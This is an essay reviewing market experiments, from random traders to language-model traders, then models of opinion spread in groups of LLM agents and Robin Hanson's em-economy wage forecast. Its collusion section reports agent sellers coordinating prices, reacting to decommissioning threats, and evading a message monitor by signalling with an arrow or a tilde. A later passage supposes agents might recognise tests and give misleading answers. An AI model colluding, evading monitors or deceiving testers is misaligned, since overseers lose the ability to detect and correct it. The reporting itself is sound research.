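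Sunder describes this as a trade-off at the level of the whole market. The higher a seller's costs, the more it wastes by displacing a cheaper seller, but the less often it gets the chance. He and Gode analysed a simplified market with one worthwhile trade and any number of unsuitable traders. They found that expected efficiency with random no-loss traders can be as low as 50 per cent if the auction ends after one round of offers, but never falls below about 81 per cent if offers can continue.

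Without the no-loss rule, the buyer who values a unit at 3 might pay 9 for it. If all six trade, the total gain is 21 − 16 = 5, no matter who trades with whom.

### Whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject the claim that prices converge in these simulations. They ran the programs with the no-loss rule and found that the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in sessions with people. The programs' prices do narrow during each period because, as Duffy explains, the traders with the most to gain have the widest range of acceptable offers and tend to trade early, which leaves traders with narrower ranges. But the programs keep no memory of earlier periods, so prices vary just as widely at the start of the next one.

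Gjerstad and Shachat describe an imaginary wheat exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624 for a contract, the second $371 and the third $736, and prices vary this widely every day. Wheat would have no settled price there. A program that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept produced prices with a median standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the no-loss rule is part of the market. Gode and Sunder had treated it as a budget constraint that the market enforces. An exchange can check whether a buyer has enough money to pay, but it cannot stop her paying more than the goods are worth to her, because only she knows their value to her. Gjerstad and Shachat write that, to enforce the rule, the organizers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra money and confiscate it. The rule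 therefore describes how the traders behave. They accept only trades that leave them no worse off, which economists call individual rationality. According to *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009), the programs were indeed more rational than people had believed, although they did not maximize anything.

The random traders also fail when supply and demand are not symmetrical. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that their average price can then be far from equilibrium, and that a probability calculation predicts the size of the error. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50, but random sellers never ask for less than 50 and often ask for much more, so the average stays above it. Cliff and Bruten then gave each trader a target profit margin, which it adjusted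 after each new offer or trade. Markets of these "zero-intelligence-plus" traders came significantly closer to the human results.

Even the high efficiency depends on a detail of the software. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all standing offers, so the programs had to make new ones. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) reports an average efficiency of 91.0 per cent across 500 simulated markets of 200 random traders with this rule. When each trader made a single offer that stayed in place, the average was 49.7 per cent. People handle some changes of this sort better than random traders do. In one experiment that Duffy surveys, the experimenters replaced each unit as soon as it was sold. Random traders' prices then did not tend to settle, while people still found an equilibrium.

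Sunder still defends the original claim, though without naming these critics. He considers the no-loss condition so weak that it is "almost indistinguishable" from limits that markets themselves impose. But he assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", which comes close to conceding Gjerstad and Shachat's point. He suggests using the random model for prices early in trading and the standard theory for where prices end up.

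The critics are right that the rules alone do not produce efficiency. This may matter little for superhuman agents, since an agent that pursues goals will seldom accept a trade that leaves it worse off. It might accept one to bankrupt a rival, or because it belongs to a group that shares profits. The evidence on prices is a bigger problem for forecasting, because prices settled only when the traders learned, and nobody knows how superhuman traders would learn from one another's offers.

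### Language models in the same market

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave the numbers from Smith's first test to 22 copies of a language model, 11 as buyers and 11 as sellers. Each market lasted five rounds, and in each round the software picked a trader at random up to 300 times. That trader could improve on the best offer on its own side or accept the best offer on the other. It had access to its own number and the history of offers and trades. Its instructions were to maximize its profit and never trade at a loss, but the exchange did not block losing trades.

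Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives their averages beside the results of the 1962 class. Smith did not report efficiency, but his records imply 100 per cent efficiency in the fifth period.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price dispersion (%)** | | | | | |
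| Students in 1962 | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| **Efficiency (%)** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 59 | 56 | 36 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 70 | 66 | 58 | 72 |

Of the three models, the smallest, GPT-5.4 mini, did best. Its markets made about six trades a round, as theory predicts, and their average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, but prices in the last round were still more than three times as dispersed as the students'. The two larger models showed no steady improvement, and markets of GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round.

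GPT-5.4 traded so little because it usually kept bargaining until the best bid and the best ask had almost met. All three models usually improved offers by one cent at a time, which keeps as much profit as possible for the trader who makes the offer. Closing the gap between a $1.50 bid and a $2.50 ask this way takes about a hundred steps, a third of all the turns in a round. Traders using Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted an offer when the gap was still about 50 cents on average, so they traded more often, but at widely scattered prices.

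The first offer in a market tended to influence the opening price of whichever side spoke second, although nothing in the rules required this. With GPT-5.4, almost every trader on the second side opened at its own limit, giving up all its possible profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that showed its reasoning. Struski and colleagues found that this reasoning contained more words about urgency and certainty when the model was about to accept an offer, and more about strategy and profit when it was changing its price by a cent. They caution that such text may not reflect what drives the decision.

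The comparison with the students is not quite fair to the models. Smith called for final offers once or twice before closing each period. The models' instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, and Struski and colleagues accept that a higher cap might have produced more trades. They also warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. The student figures come from a single class, while each figure for a model is an average over ten markets. The random programs' 98.7 per cent does not show that they did better than the language models, because Gode and Sunder's programs had different values and costs, and every trade in their market cancelled the standing offers.

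The experiment does show that the same rules and the same private numbers can lead to very different totals. Only the traders changed between the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini markets, but fourth-round efficiency was 36 per cent with one model and 89 per cent with the other. All 22 traders in a market were copies of one model, so a reluctance to accept offers affected both buyers and sellers and did not average out.

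### Sellers who can send messages

The students could only shout offers to the whole room, but sellers in real markets sometimes talk to one another. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language-model sellers can do the same. Each of five buyers valued one lot of metal at $100, and each of five sellers could supply one at a cost of $80. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with instructions to make as much profit as possible but no suggestion of fixing prices. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. In ten more, the sellers could not communicate.

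A second model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it for signs of coordination. The scores were significantly higher when sellers could message one another. Asking prices in that case also stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together. Without messages, they were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

The sellers did not clearly profit from this. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while total profit was lower with messages, at $451 against $613. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. If all five sellers had sold one lot in every round at $90.52, they would have earned about $1,580 together. They evidently held out for prices that the buyers would not pay and lost many sales, much as GPT-5.4 did in the market with Smith's numbers.

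In another version, each seller received a message from its company's chief executive, threatening to decommission it if its profit margins were too low. The average trade price rose to $96.26, and this time the interval was well above the one without the threat. Total profit was still only $378. Agrawal and colleagues also tried the opposite pressure, telling sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and could have their licences revoked. The average price fell to $86.24. When the monitor caught sellers colluding, the software cut their messages to five characters, but some sellers kept signalling with a single arrow or a tilde. With both the threat and the monitor, the price stayed at about $96.

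Any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand in this auction, because all five sellers are willing to sell and all five buyers are willing to buy throughout that range. It is therefore not obvious what price counts as collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price, but this is a convention about fair shares. At $96, the sellers still get more of the gain from each trade than the buyers do.

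Agrawal and colleagues also interpret repeated one-cent cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between sellers. Struski and colleagues dispute this, because their traders moved in one-cent steps without being able to send messages. They add that prices above the competitive level are weak evidence of collusion among language models, since models that are not colluding may also fail to reach that level. The attempts to coordinate are better evidence, because they became more frequent when sellers could send messages, and the sellers sometimes wrote down their plans.

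### Stronger bargainers under the same rules

None of these models was superhuman, and some of their mistakes were elementary. A trader who holds out for one more cent until the round ends earns nothing. A superhuman agent should notice this and accept a little earlier. It may also find ways to repair bad trades. In the six-trader market, the seller with a cost of 9 could pay the seller with a cost of 5 to supply the promised unit, which would save 4 and bring the total gain back from 7 to 11. Experimenters usually forbid such subcontracting, but real agents might find it easy to arrange.

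There is also reason to expect stronger bargainers to do worse. Sunder cites the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who showed in 1972 that traders can have an incentive to hide how much they want something. A buyer who would pay $3.25 does better if the sellers think she would pay only $2.10. Skilful traders on both sides could keep misleading each other and miss worthwhile trades, and the low volume in the GPT-5.4 markets looks like a crude version of this. Two results from very different markets are not enough to tell whether stronger bargainers would do better or worse, and nobody has run the experiment with superhuman traders.

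Skill also affects who gets the gains, even in a market that works well. Cliff's *ZIP60* notes that in later experiments with people and programs in the same double auction, zero-intelligence-plus traders, which follow a simple rule for adjusting their margins, outperformed the humans. If superhuman sellers could keep a price agreement secret and knew the most each buyer would pay, they might sell every unit worth selling and still take nearly all the profit. A forecast that the market would be efficient would then be correct, but it would not show how little the buyers would gain.

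The numbers on the cards still limit the outcome, however well the traders bargain. With the 1962 cards, if nobody trades at a loss, every price lies between $0.75 and $3.25 and the total gain cannot exceed $7.50. A forecaster can be sure of this without knowing whether the traders are students, programs or something cleverer. Predicting a price near $2.00 requires further assumptions, at least that buyers compete with one another, that sellers do too, and that trades happen before time runs out.

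All these auctions also fixed the number of traders in advance. A group of sellers earning $16 on every $80 lot would attract new sellers in an open market, and Robin Hanson's forecast for an economy of copied minds relies on that kind of entry.

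## Predicting groups of language-model agents

Competition tends to correct a stray auction price, but shifts in opinion often reinforce themselves. If most of an office favours one restaurant for the Christmas lunch, some of the others go along, and the larger majority then persuades still more people. A small accidental lead can grow until it decides the matter for everyone. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether an outsider can still forecast the behaviour of groups of language-model agents that influence one another in this way.

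### How a group settles on one opinion

The simplest model of this process comes from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each agent holds one of two opinions, +1 or −1, and m is the group's average. If 60 of 100 agents hold +1, m is 0.2. From time to time an agent looks at m and chooses again, picking +1 with probability ½(1 + tanh(Km)). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and K is the strength of the pull toward the majority. At K = 0 each choice is a coin toss, and at very large K the agent almost always joins the majority. This is called a mean-field model because each agent responds to the group's average, not to other agents individually.

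The average stops moving when the agents' choices reproduce it, that is, when m = tanh(Km). With K = 0.5, a group that starts at m = 0.2 moves to about 0.10 once everyone has chosen again, then to 0.05, and approaches an even split. With K = 1.5, the same group moves to 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55 and settles near 0.86, where 93 per cent of the agents hold +1. If it started at −0.2, it would settle near −0.86. When m is small, tanh(Km) almost equals Km, so a small lead shrinks if K is below 1 and grows if K is above 1.

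Someone who knows that K is 1.5 can predict that a lopsided majority will form, and how large it will be, without knowing which opinion will win. If 100 agents choose their starting opinions by coin toss, m typically starts about 0.1 away from zero, and the group amplifies this random imbalance. Across many such groups, the final values of m average about zero, but hardly any group ends there. Adding agents doesn't make the winning opinion easier to predict, although adding molecules does make the pressure of a gas steadier. With a million agents, m still ends near +0.86 or −0.86, depending on a smaller random imbalance at the start.

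A slight preference makes the winner much easier to forecast. Suppose K is still 1.5, but an agent in an evenly divided group has a 55 per cent chance of choosing +1. The condition becomes m = tanh(1.5m + 0.1), and the group can settle near +0.89 or near −0.80. The dividing line between these outcomes is now about −0.21, so +1 wins unless more than 60 per cent of the agents start at −1. If 100 agents choose their starting positions by tossing fair coins, −1 wins only about 2 per cent of the time (ignoring chance in their later choices). Yet an experimenter who asked one agent 100 times would expect 55 answers of +1, give or take 5, and could easily miss the preference.

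### How strongly language models follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured K for language models. They gave each agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. They repeatedly picked one agent, gave it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked it to choose one. In groups of 50, the choices followed the tanh curve for nine of the ten models they tested. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against a small majority.

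K differed a great deal between models. Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A K above 1 is not enough for complete agreement. When all N agents agree, each agent that chooses again defects with a probability close to e^(−2K), so we expect about N × e^(−2K) defectors each time everyone chooses. That number falls below one when K exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

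For most models, K also fell as the group grew, so De Marzo and colleagues could estimate the size beyond which a group would practically never agree. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents split into separate groups whenever they failed to agree, and kept splitting until the groups were small enough to stay together.

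The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 relationships that a person can maintain. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number doesn't come from showing people a list of one another's votes. But if the trend held for superhuman agents, very large groups of them would agree on questions where they had no basis for choosing except one another's votes. Forecasters could then predict that the agents would agree without knowing what they would agree on. On most questions that matter, however, superhuman agents would have other reasons to prefer one answer.

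### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Agents can reach a consensus even if none of them sees the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked both members of each pair to pick one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. All the agents in every group still ended up choosing the same letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached a consensus.

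Some letters won far more often than others, whereas each would have won equally often if the letters were interchangeable. Part of the reason was the preferences of individual agents. Agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A, and so did their groups. When the choice was limited to ten letters that did not include A, agents running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference in their first choice, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

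Ashery and colleagues traced this to memory by reducing the game to two letters. After a match, an agent nearly always kept its letter (99.4 per cent of the time in one set of tests), and after a mismatch it nearly always switched (97.3 per cent). By the third game, agents no longer treated the letters alike. After one history of games with M and Q, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The difference grew as more agents met the favoured letter in successful games. A first choice that shows no clear bias is weak evidence that agents have no preference, since even a five-point tilt can decide the outcome in the mean-field model. The 40-point gap between the swapped histories is much stronger evidence that they do have one. Anyone forecasting the group would have to test agents with the memories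 they will have.

Once established, a convention lasted until a committed minority attacked it. The mean-field model shows why the attack succeeds suddenly once the minority is large enough. Suppose a group with K = 1.5 has settled at an average of −0.86, and a share c of its members now holds +1 whatever the others do. The average m then settles where m = c + (1 − c)tanh(Km). With 5 per cent committed, m moves only to about −0.68. With 10 per cent, the negative solution no longer exists, and m moves to about +0.88. The tipping point is about 9 per cent at K = 1.5, 16 per cent at K = 2 and 24 per cent at K = 3, so the minority has to be larger when agents conform more strongly.

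Ashery and colleagues ran the same attack on their agents by adding some that always played the losing letter. The group stayed mixed until this minority passed a threshold size, above which everyone adopted its letter. The threshold varied with the model and with the letter. Displacing a letter that usually won from a fresh start took a larger minority than displacing one that usually lost. Estimates for other populations vary even more. Theoretical models put the critical share between 10 and 40 per cent, and laboratory experiments with people support 25 per cent, but some studies of real societies have found minorities as small as 0.3 per cent changing a language or a social norm. A forecaster can expect a tipping point but cannot assume that its value in one population applies to another.

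### Ten thousand groups with friends and opponents

Most agents will hear from a few particular contacts, some of whom they trust more than others. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 10,000 such groups, usually with 32 agents and eight rounds. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For mathematics problems, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem, which gave the agents different expertise. For political statements, each agent had a short profile based on a real person.

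The agents communicated only along the links of a signed network, in which each link was either friendly or unfriendly. Each agent first answered alone. In each round, it then sent its contacts a short message giving its answer and one reason, read the messages from its friendly and unfriendly contacts in separate lists, and answered again. El and colleagues sampled every answer five times and took the majority. The main data set covers four small models, 60 questions and ten networks, with four repeats of each combination, for a total of 9,600 groups.

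The groups typically began undecided and grew more convinced. On the mathematics, majorities switched from wrong to correct more often than from correct to wrong. On the political statements, groups running on three of the four models drifted to the political right.

El and colleagues then fitted a rule to the changes from one round to the next. Let F be the sum of the friendly contacts' opinions, each +1 or −1, and U the same sum for the unfriendly contacts. The rule computes

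h = β₊F − β₋U + β₀(F + U) + g

and gives the agent a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−h)) of choosing +1. Here β₀ is the pull of any contact at all, β₊ the extra pull of a friendly one and β₋ the push of an unfriendly one. These are the "three couplings". The term g is the agent's own leaning, which the rule estimates from its profile and the question. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the fitted values were β₊ = 2.39, β₋ = 1.08 and β₀ = 0.61. Suppose an agent with no leaning has a single contact, who holds +1. If the contact is friendly, h is 3.00 and the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 95 per cent. If the contact is unfriendly, h is −0.47 and the probability is 38 per cent.

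In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents moved toward the opinions of even their unfriendly contacts. Two hostile camps can last only if they repel each other, so most groups moved toward consensus. El and colleagues also varied the noise in the fitted rule and found that all eight combinations fell in the range where majorities form, the counterpart of a K above 1. On the mathematics questions, contacts with the correct answer influenced agents more than those without it, which gives a forecaster some idea of which side will win.

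Agents seldom changed their answers, so a rule that always predicts no change got 77 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's next political answers right without predicting any switches. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which here averages accuracy over four classes of answer, defined by whether the agent had just switched or stayed and whether the answer was +1 or −1. Always predicting no change scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure one round ahead. Over a whole run, the rule starts from the agents' first answers and then uses its own predictions as input.

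The table gives scores for groups of 32 GPT-4o-mini agents and for a later test with 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. "Group average" is a mean-field model with personal leanings. "One coupling" is a model in which friendly contacts attract exactly as strongly as unfriendly ones repel.

| Agents, questions and forecast | No change | Leaning only | Group average | One coupling | Three couplings |
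|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, political, next round | 50.0 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| 32, political, whole run | 64.5 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 76.2 |
| 32, mathematics, next round | 50.0 | 49.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 86.2 |
| 32, mathematics, whole run | 55.6 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 68.2 |
| 64, political, next round | 50.0 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 81.9 |
| 64, political, whole run | 63.3 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 70.4 |
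| 64, mathematics, next round | 50.0 | 48.4 | 75.0 | 48.4 | 80.0 |
| 64, mathematics, whole run | 57.7 | 48.4 | 70.9 | 47.9 | 67.4 |

Across the four small models, the rule with three couplings scored 75 to 86 one round ahead and 61 to 77 over whole runs, on questions not used to fit it. It also worked on networks with new shapes. For the 64 agents, El and colleagues fitted new coefficients. The rule was the best method one round ahead, but over whole runs on the mathematics, the group average alone scored higher, 70.9 against 67.4. El and colleagues nevertheless report that the rule remained the best method. This test was also small, with one network, one run per question and 30 held-out questions.

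El and colleagues also tested whether the rule predicts the right mix of outcomes. They sorted groups into five classes. A group that began evenly divided could stay divided or form a majority, while one that began with a majority could keep it, lose it or switch to the opposite one. They ran the rule forward from the agents' real first answers, keeping its randomness, and compared the predicted share of groups in each class with the real share. The average gap was about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest was about 10. A small average gap doesn't show that the rule predicts rare outcomes well, since a forecast of zero for a class that holds 4 per cent of groups is only 4 points off. The gaps were this small even though the rule overstated how many agents switch back and forth repeatedly. Many of these errors cancelled, because a wrongly predicted switch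 to +1 and another to −1 leave the total unchanged.

No rule could have predicted individual groups as well, because each group had four runs with the same agents, question and network, and the four often ended in different classes. In groups running on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3.5-9B, the starting majority weakened or reversed about one time in nine. A forecaster could know that proportion without being able to tell which groups' majorities would weaken or reverse.

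### Why good next-round predictions can give bad group forecasts

In a forecast of a whole run, a mistake about round one becomes part of the input for round two. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examines when such mistakes spoil the forecast for the group. Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of the published runs from El and colleagues with rules similar in form to the original. Most of these rules left out the agents' profiles and the content of the questions, so the results do not test the original rule.

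Adding the opinions of agents' contacts to a rule improved its predictions of the agents' next opinions in all 16 combinations of model, type of question and type of test. On new questions, it also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion when Itkin pooled the results, but the group forecast clearly improved in only six of the separate combinations. When the test also used new network shapes, the pooled improvement was clear only after Itkin added information about profiles and questions.

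The ranking of the rules reversed completely for Llama agents discussing political statements on new networks. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table.

| Information the rule uses | Error in agents' next opinions | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other agents | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The group's average and each agent's contacts | 0.145 | 0.531 |

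An error of 0.531 in the average opinion means the forecast put a net 27 per cent of the agents on the wrong side. The rule that ignored other agents misplaced about 9 per cent. Itkin picked this case after seeing the results, and it rests on six statements, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does.

The mean-field model offers one possible explanation for why a rule that includes influence between agents could predict well one round ahead but poorly over eight. When agents follow one another strongly, a group that starts near the dividing line ends far to one side of it. A rule can describe that pull well and still place the line slightly wrong. This causes little error one round ahead, because the group has hardly moved. Over eight rounds, the rule may send the whole group to the wrong end, while a rule without influence between agents cannot amplify the error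 in this way. Itkin did not isolate the cause and also mentions poor fitting, missing information and chance.

Similarly, adding earlier opinions to the rules improved predictions of the next opinion in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not clearly improve forecasts for the group. In new simulations, it seemed to make group forecasts worse for agents running on Gemma and better for those running on Qwen. This difference did not reappear when Itkin fixed the method in advance and tested 24 more statements.

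Watching the start of a discussion helped more. After observing three rounds, Itkin forecast the next three for the Qwen agents with a rule that uses only two numbers: the chance that an agent now at +1 will be at +1 in the next round, and the chance that an agent now at −1 will be at +1 in the next round. The rule ignores the agents' contacts. A network rule that Itkin fitted to the same three rounds made errors 10.7 times as large on one measure and 4.5 times as large on another. For Gemma, neither rule was reliably better.

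### Two of ten contacts and twenty of a hundred

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies how political posts spread among 1,000 agents, all running on the small model Mistral 7B. A few agents shared a post at the start. Each time one of an agent's contacts shared the post, the software told the agent how many of its contacts had shared it so far and asked whether it would share it too. Agents could not unshare a post, and the spread ended when no new agents shared it.

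Baumann and Starnini measured an agent's response in isolation. They wrote f(m, k) for the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared (m is now a count, not an average opinion). For each pair of numbers, they asked the model 200 times and took the proportion of yes answers. An agent with several sharing contacts has had several chances to say yes, so the theory has to account for all of them. If the agent shares with probability 0.1 after the first contact shares, 0.2 after the second and 0.4 after the third, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57 per cent. The rest of the calculation resembles solving m = tanh(Km) for the average opinion. It solves for the level of sharing among contacts that leads agents to share at that same level, with a separate response for each number of contacts.

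The calculation closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly reaches most of the network. On a network where a few agents have very many contacts, between 6 and 15 per cent of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half of them, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini's forecasts went wrong when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. An agent with 2 of its 10 contacts sharing a post also shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with 20 of 100 contacts sharing did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. A forecast based only on the fraction of contacts sharing gives both agents the same probability. On the network with a few highly connected agents, a response averaged over numbers of contacts predicted that posts would take off even if almost no agents shared them at first.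 When the response was measured separately for each number of contacts, the forecast was that 4 to 13 per cent of agents had to share a post before it took off. The average was wrong because it gave every number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Numbers of ten or more made up 94 per cent of the weight, but only 11 per cent of agents had that many contacts.

The error varied in direction. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun.", the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, while the averaged response gave 45 per cent. On a sparse network, the averaged forecast for this post was too low by up to half the population. A correction factor based only on the network could not fix this, because the error also depended on the post. The error vanished only when every agent had the same number of contacts.

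Baumann and Starnini also tried measuring the response in one large group, much as De Marzo and colleagues did. They applied the response for 155 contacts to every agent, and the errors were at least as large as with the average, with one accidental exception.

They note that their successful forecasts are unsurprising, because the simulated agents knew only the post and the two numbers, so a full table of responses describes them completely. The failures are more informative because they came from measurements that a sensible researcher might have thought good enough. The results rest on a single model and a single prompt, and they took about two million queries per post.

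### Agents that an outsider cannot question

Baumann and Starnini could rely on measurements because a language model given the same prompt behaves the same way alone as in a group. An agent with a long memory never gets exactly the same prompt twice, so a table of its responses would need an entry for every history. A superhuman agent with a stake in the outcome might also recognise the test and give misleading answers. Its owner might not let outsiders query it two million times, or at all.

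The tasks were also much simpler than those that would matter in a world of superhuman agents. The experimenters wrote both options and decided who could talk to whom. An agent could not propose a third answer, drop an unhelpful contact or make a deal with another agent, and it gained nothing by proving a forecaster wrong. None of the models was superhuman. The most capable ones were used in the test with 64 agents, where a plain average outperformed the more detailed rule on one of the two kinds of question.

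The form of the mean-field model may generalize better than its fitted values. Nine quite different language models followed the same curve, each with its own K. An outsider who could only watch a group of superhuman agents might estimate K from how often agents in the minority change sides, and use it to judge whether the group will stay divided or converge. The outsider would need a new estimate whenever the group or the question changed, because K fell as groups grew and the response to a post about gun rights differed from the response to one about migration.

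## Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson has tried to forecast a population that does not exist yet, so he could not question its members the way researchers questioned language models before forecasting groups of them. He imagines people copying minds as they now copy software, and he uses ordinary supply and demand to work out what would happen to wages.

### Workers that a factory can copy

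In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson supposed that intelligence might be very hard to design, and that computers as powerful as a brain would arrive before anyone knew how to program them to think. Engineers might copy a brain instead. They would need a good model of each small part, such as a brain cell, and a scan showing how the parts of one person's brain connect. A computer simulating all the parts together should respond as that person would. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. He called the result an upload, and later an "em", short for emulation.

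Hanson thought most of the future was too foggy to forecast, but he saw uploads as an exception, "more like a crack of dawn". Raising and training a new human worker takes about two decades, while making a new upload takes as long as a factory needs to build a computer, and the upload starts with all of the original's training.

Hanson's example was a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself around. If someone offered to pay for a copy, she might agree as long as it could earn enough to find its life worth living. While the wage stays above that minimum, she has reason to agree to more copies, even ones that start out in debt for the computers they run on. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. Other lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but the wage still falls because her copies can fill the whole market. Hanson concluded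 that the wage would fall close to the lowest that any such lawyer would accept, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her.

The lawyers' wage depends on the most willing worker, however unusual she is, whereas the insurer's forecast depends on the average policyholder.

Wages could stop falling if almost every capable upload decided that copies were not worth making at the going wage, or if wages reached subsistence, where a further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that it would not cover even the worker's lower cost. Hanson expected subsistence to be the lasting limit, because the uploads who multiply fastest would be those willing to work for little.

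### From $50 an hour to $1

Suppose 1,000 copies have just replaced the people in a trade that pays $50 an hour, and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. Each copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so anyone who can make another has a reason to do so. Adding copies lowers the wage, and the reason to add more disappears when the wage reaches $1, because another copy would make no profit. Economists call this the zero-profit condition.

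The elasticity of demand determines how much the extra copies lower the wage. It is the percentage change in the hours employers want for each one per cent change in the wage. If the elasticity is −1, employers spend the same total whatever the wage, here $50,000 an hour, so doubling the number of copies halves the wage. If the number of copies doubles every month, the wage falls from $50 to $25 after one month, $12.50 after two and $1.56 after five. It reaches $1 after about 5.6 months, when there are 50,000 copies.

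With an elasticity of −0.5, the wage reaches $1 in less than three months, when there are about 7,000 copies. With an elasticity of −2, it takes more than eleven months and 2.5 million copies. The final wage is $1 in every case. The starting point also affects the timing. If a single copy joins a million human workers and the elasticity is −1, there are 4,096 copies after a year and the wage has fallen by only 20 cents. After two years there are nearly 17 million copies and the wage is below $3.

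The wage would not fall if demand for the trade's work also doubled every month. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on the copies multiplying faster than the demand for their work, as he expected them to.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson added two items to the running cost. One is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If training costs $2 million and each copy works for 2,000 hours, this adds $100 an hour with ten copies, but a tenth of a cent with a million. The other is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete. A firm can't recover the cost of training a second em if competition drives the wage down to the running cost, so a firm that expects this may not train one for a rare trade. Wages in such trades could stay well above the cost of the hardware.

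The cost of an em's work depends on how much the em rests. If hardware costs $1 an hour, an em that works eight hours and rests sixteen must earn $3 per hour worked, while a copy that ends after its eight hours of work needs only $1. Hanson expected most em workers to be short-lived copies for this reason. Running a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much, so speed makes little difference to the cost of a given amount of thought.

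### What the argument uses about minds

Hanson's forecast assumes that people can copy a mind cheaply, that the copies do the job about as well as the original, that at least a few capable minds will accept low pay, and that the minds or their owners compete. It does not depend on how a mind reaches its conclusions, whether it is conscious, or what it wants beyond its minimum pay. The legal status of the copies also matters little for the wage. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determine the price of work, but not whether the copies would be slaves or citizens.

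The argument does not require brain scans. Language models are already workers that anyone with the files can copy, and nobody made them by scanning a brain. The argument could therefore hold even if the economist Arnold Kling (2008) was right to doubt that anyone could build a brain emulator. Kling's reason was that the brain depends on the body's experiences. He could not see how an emulator that had never learned to catch a baseball in his body could make that body catch one.

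The argument would also apply to a superhuman agent. Suppose a new kind of mind costs $1 an hour to run and does in one hour what others do in ten. Competition among its copies would push the price of work that takes others an hour down to 10 cents. Humans could measure its output and cost even if they had no idea how it did the job.

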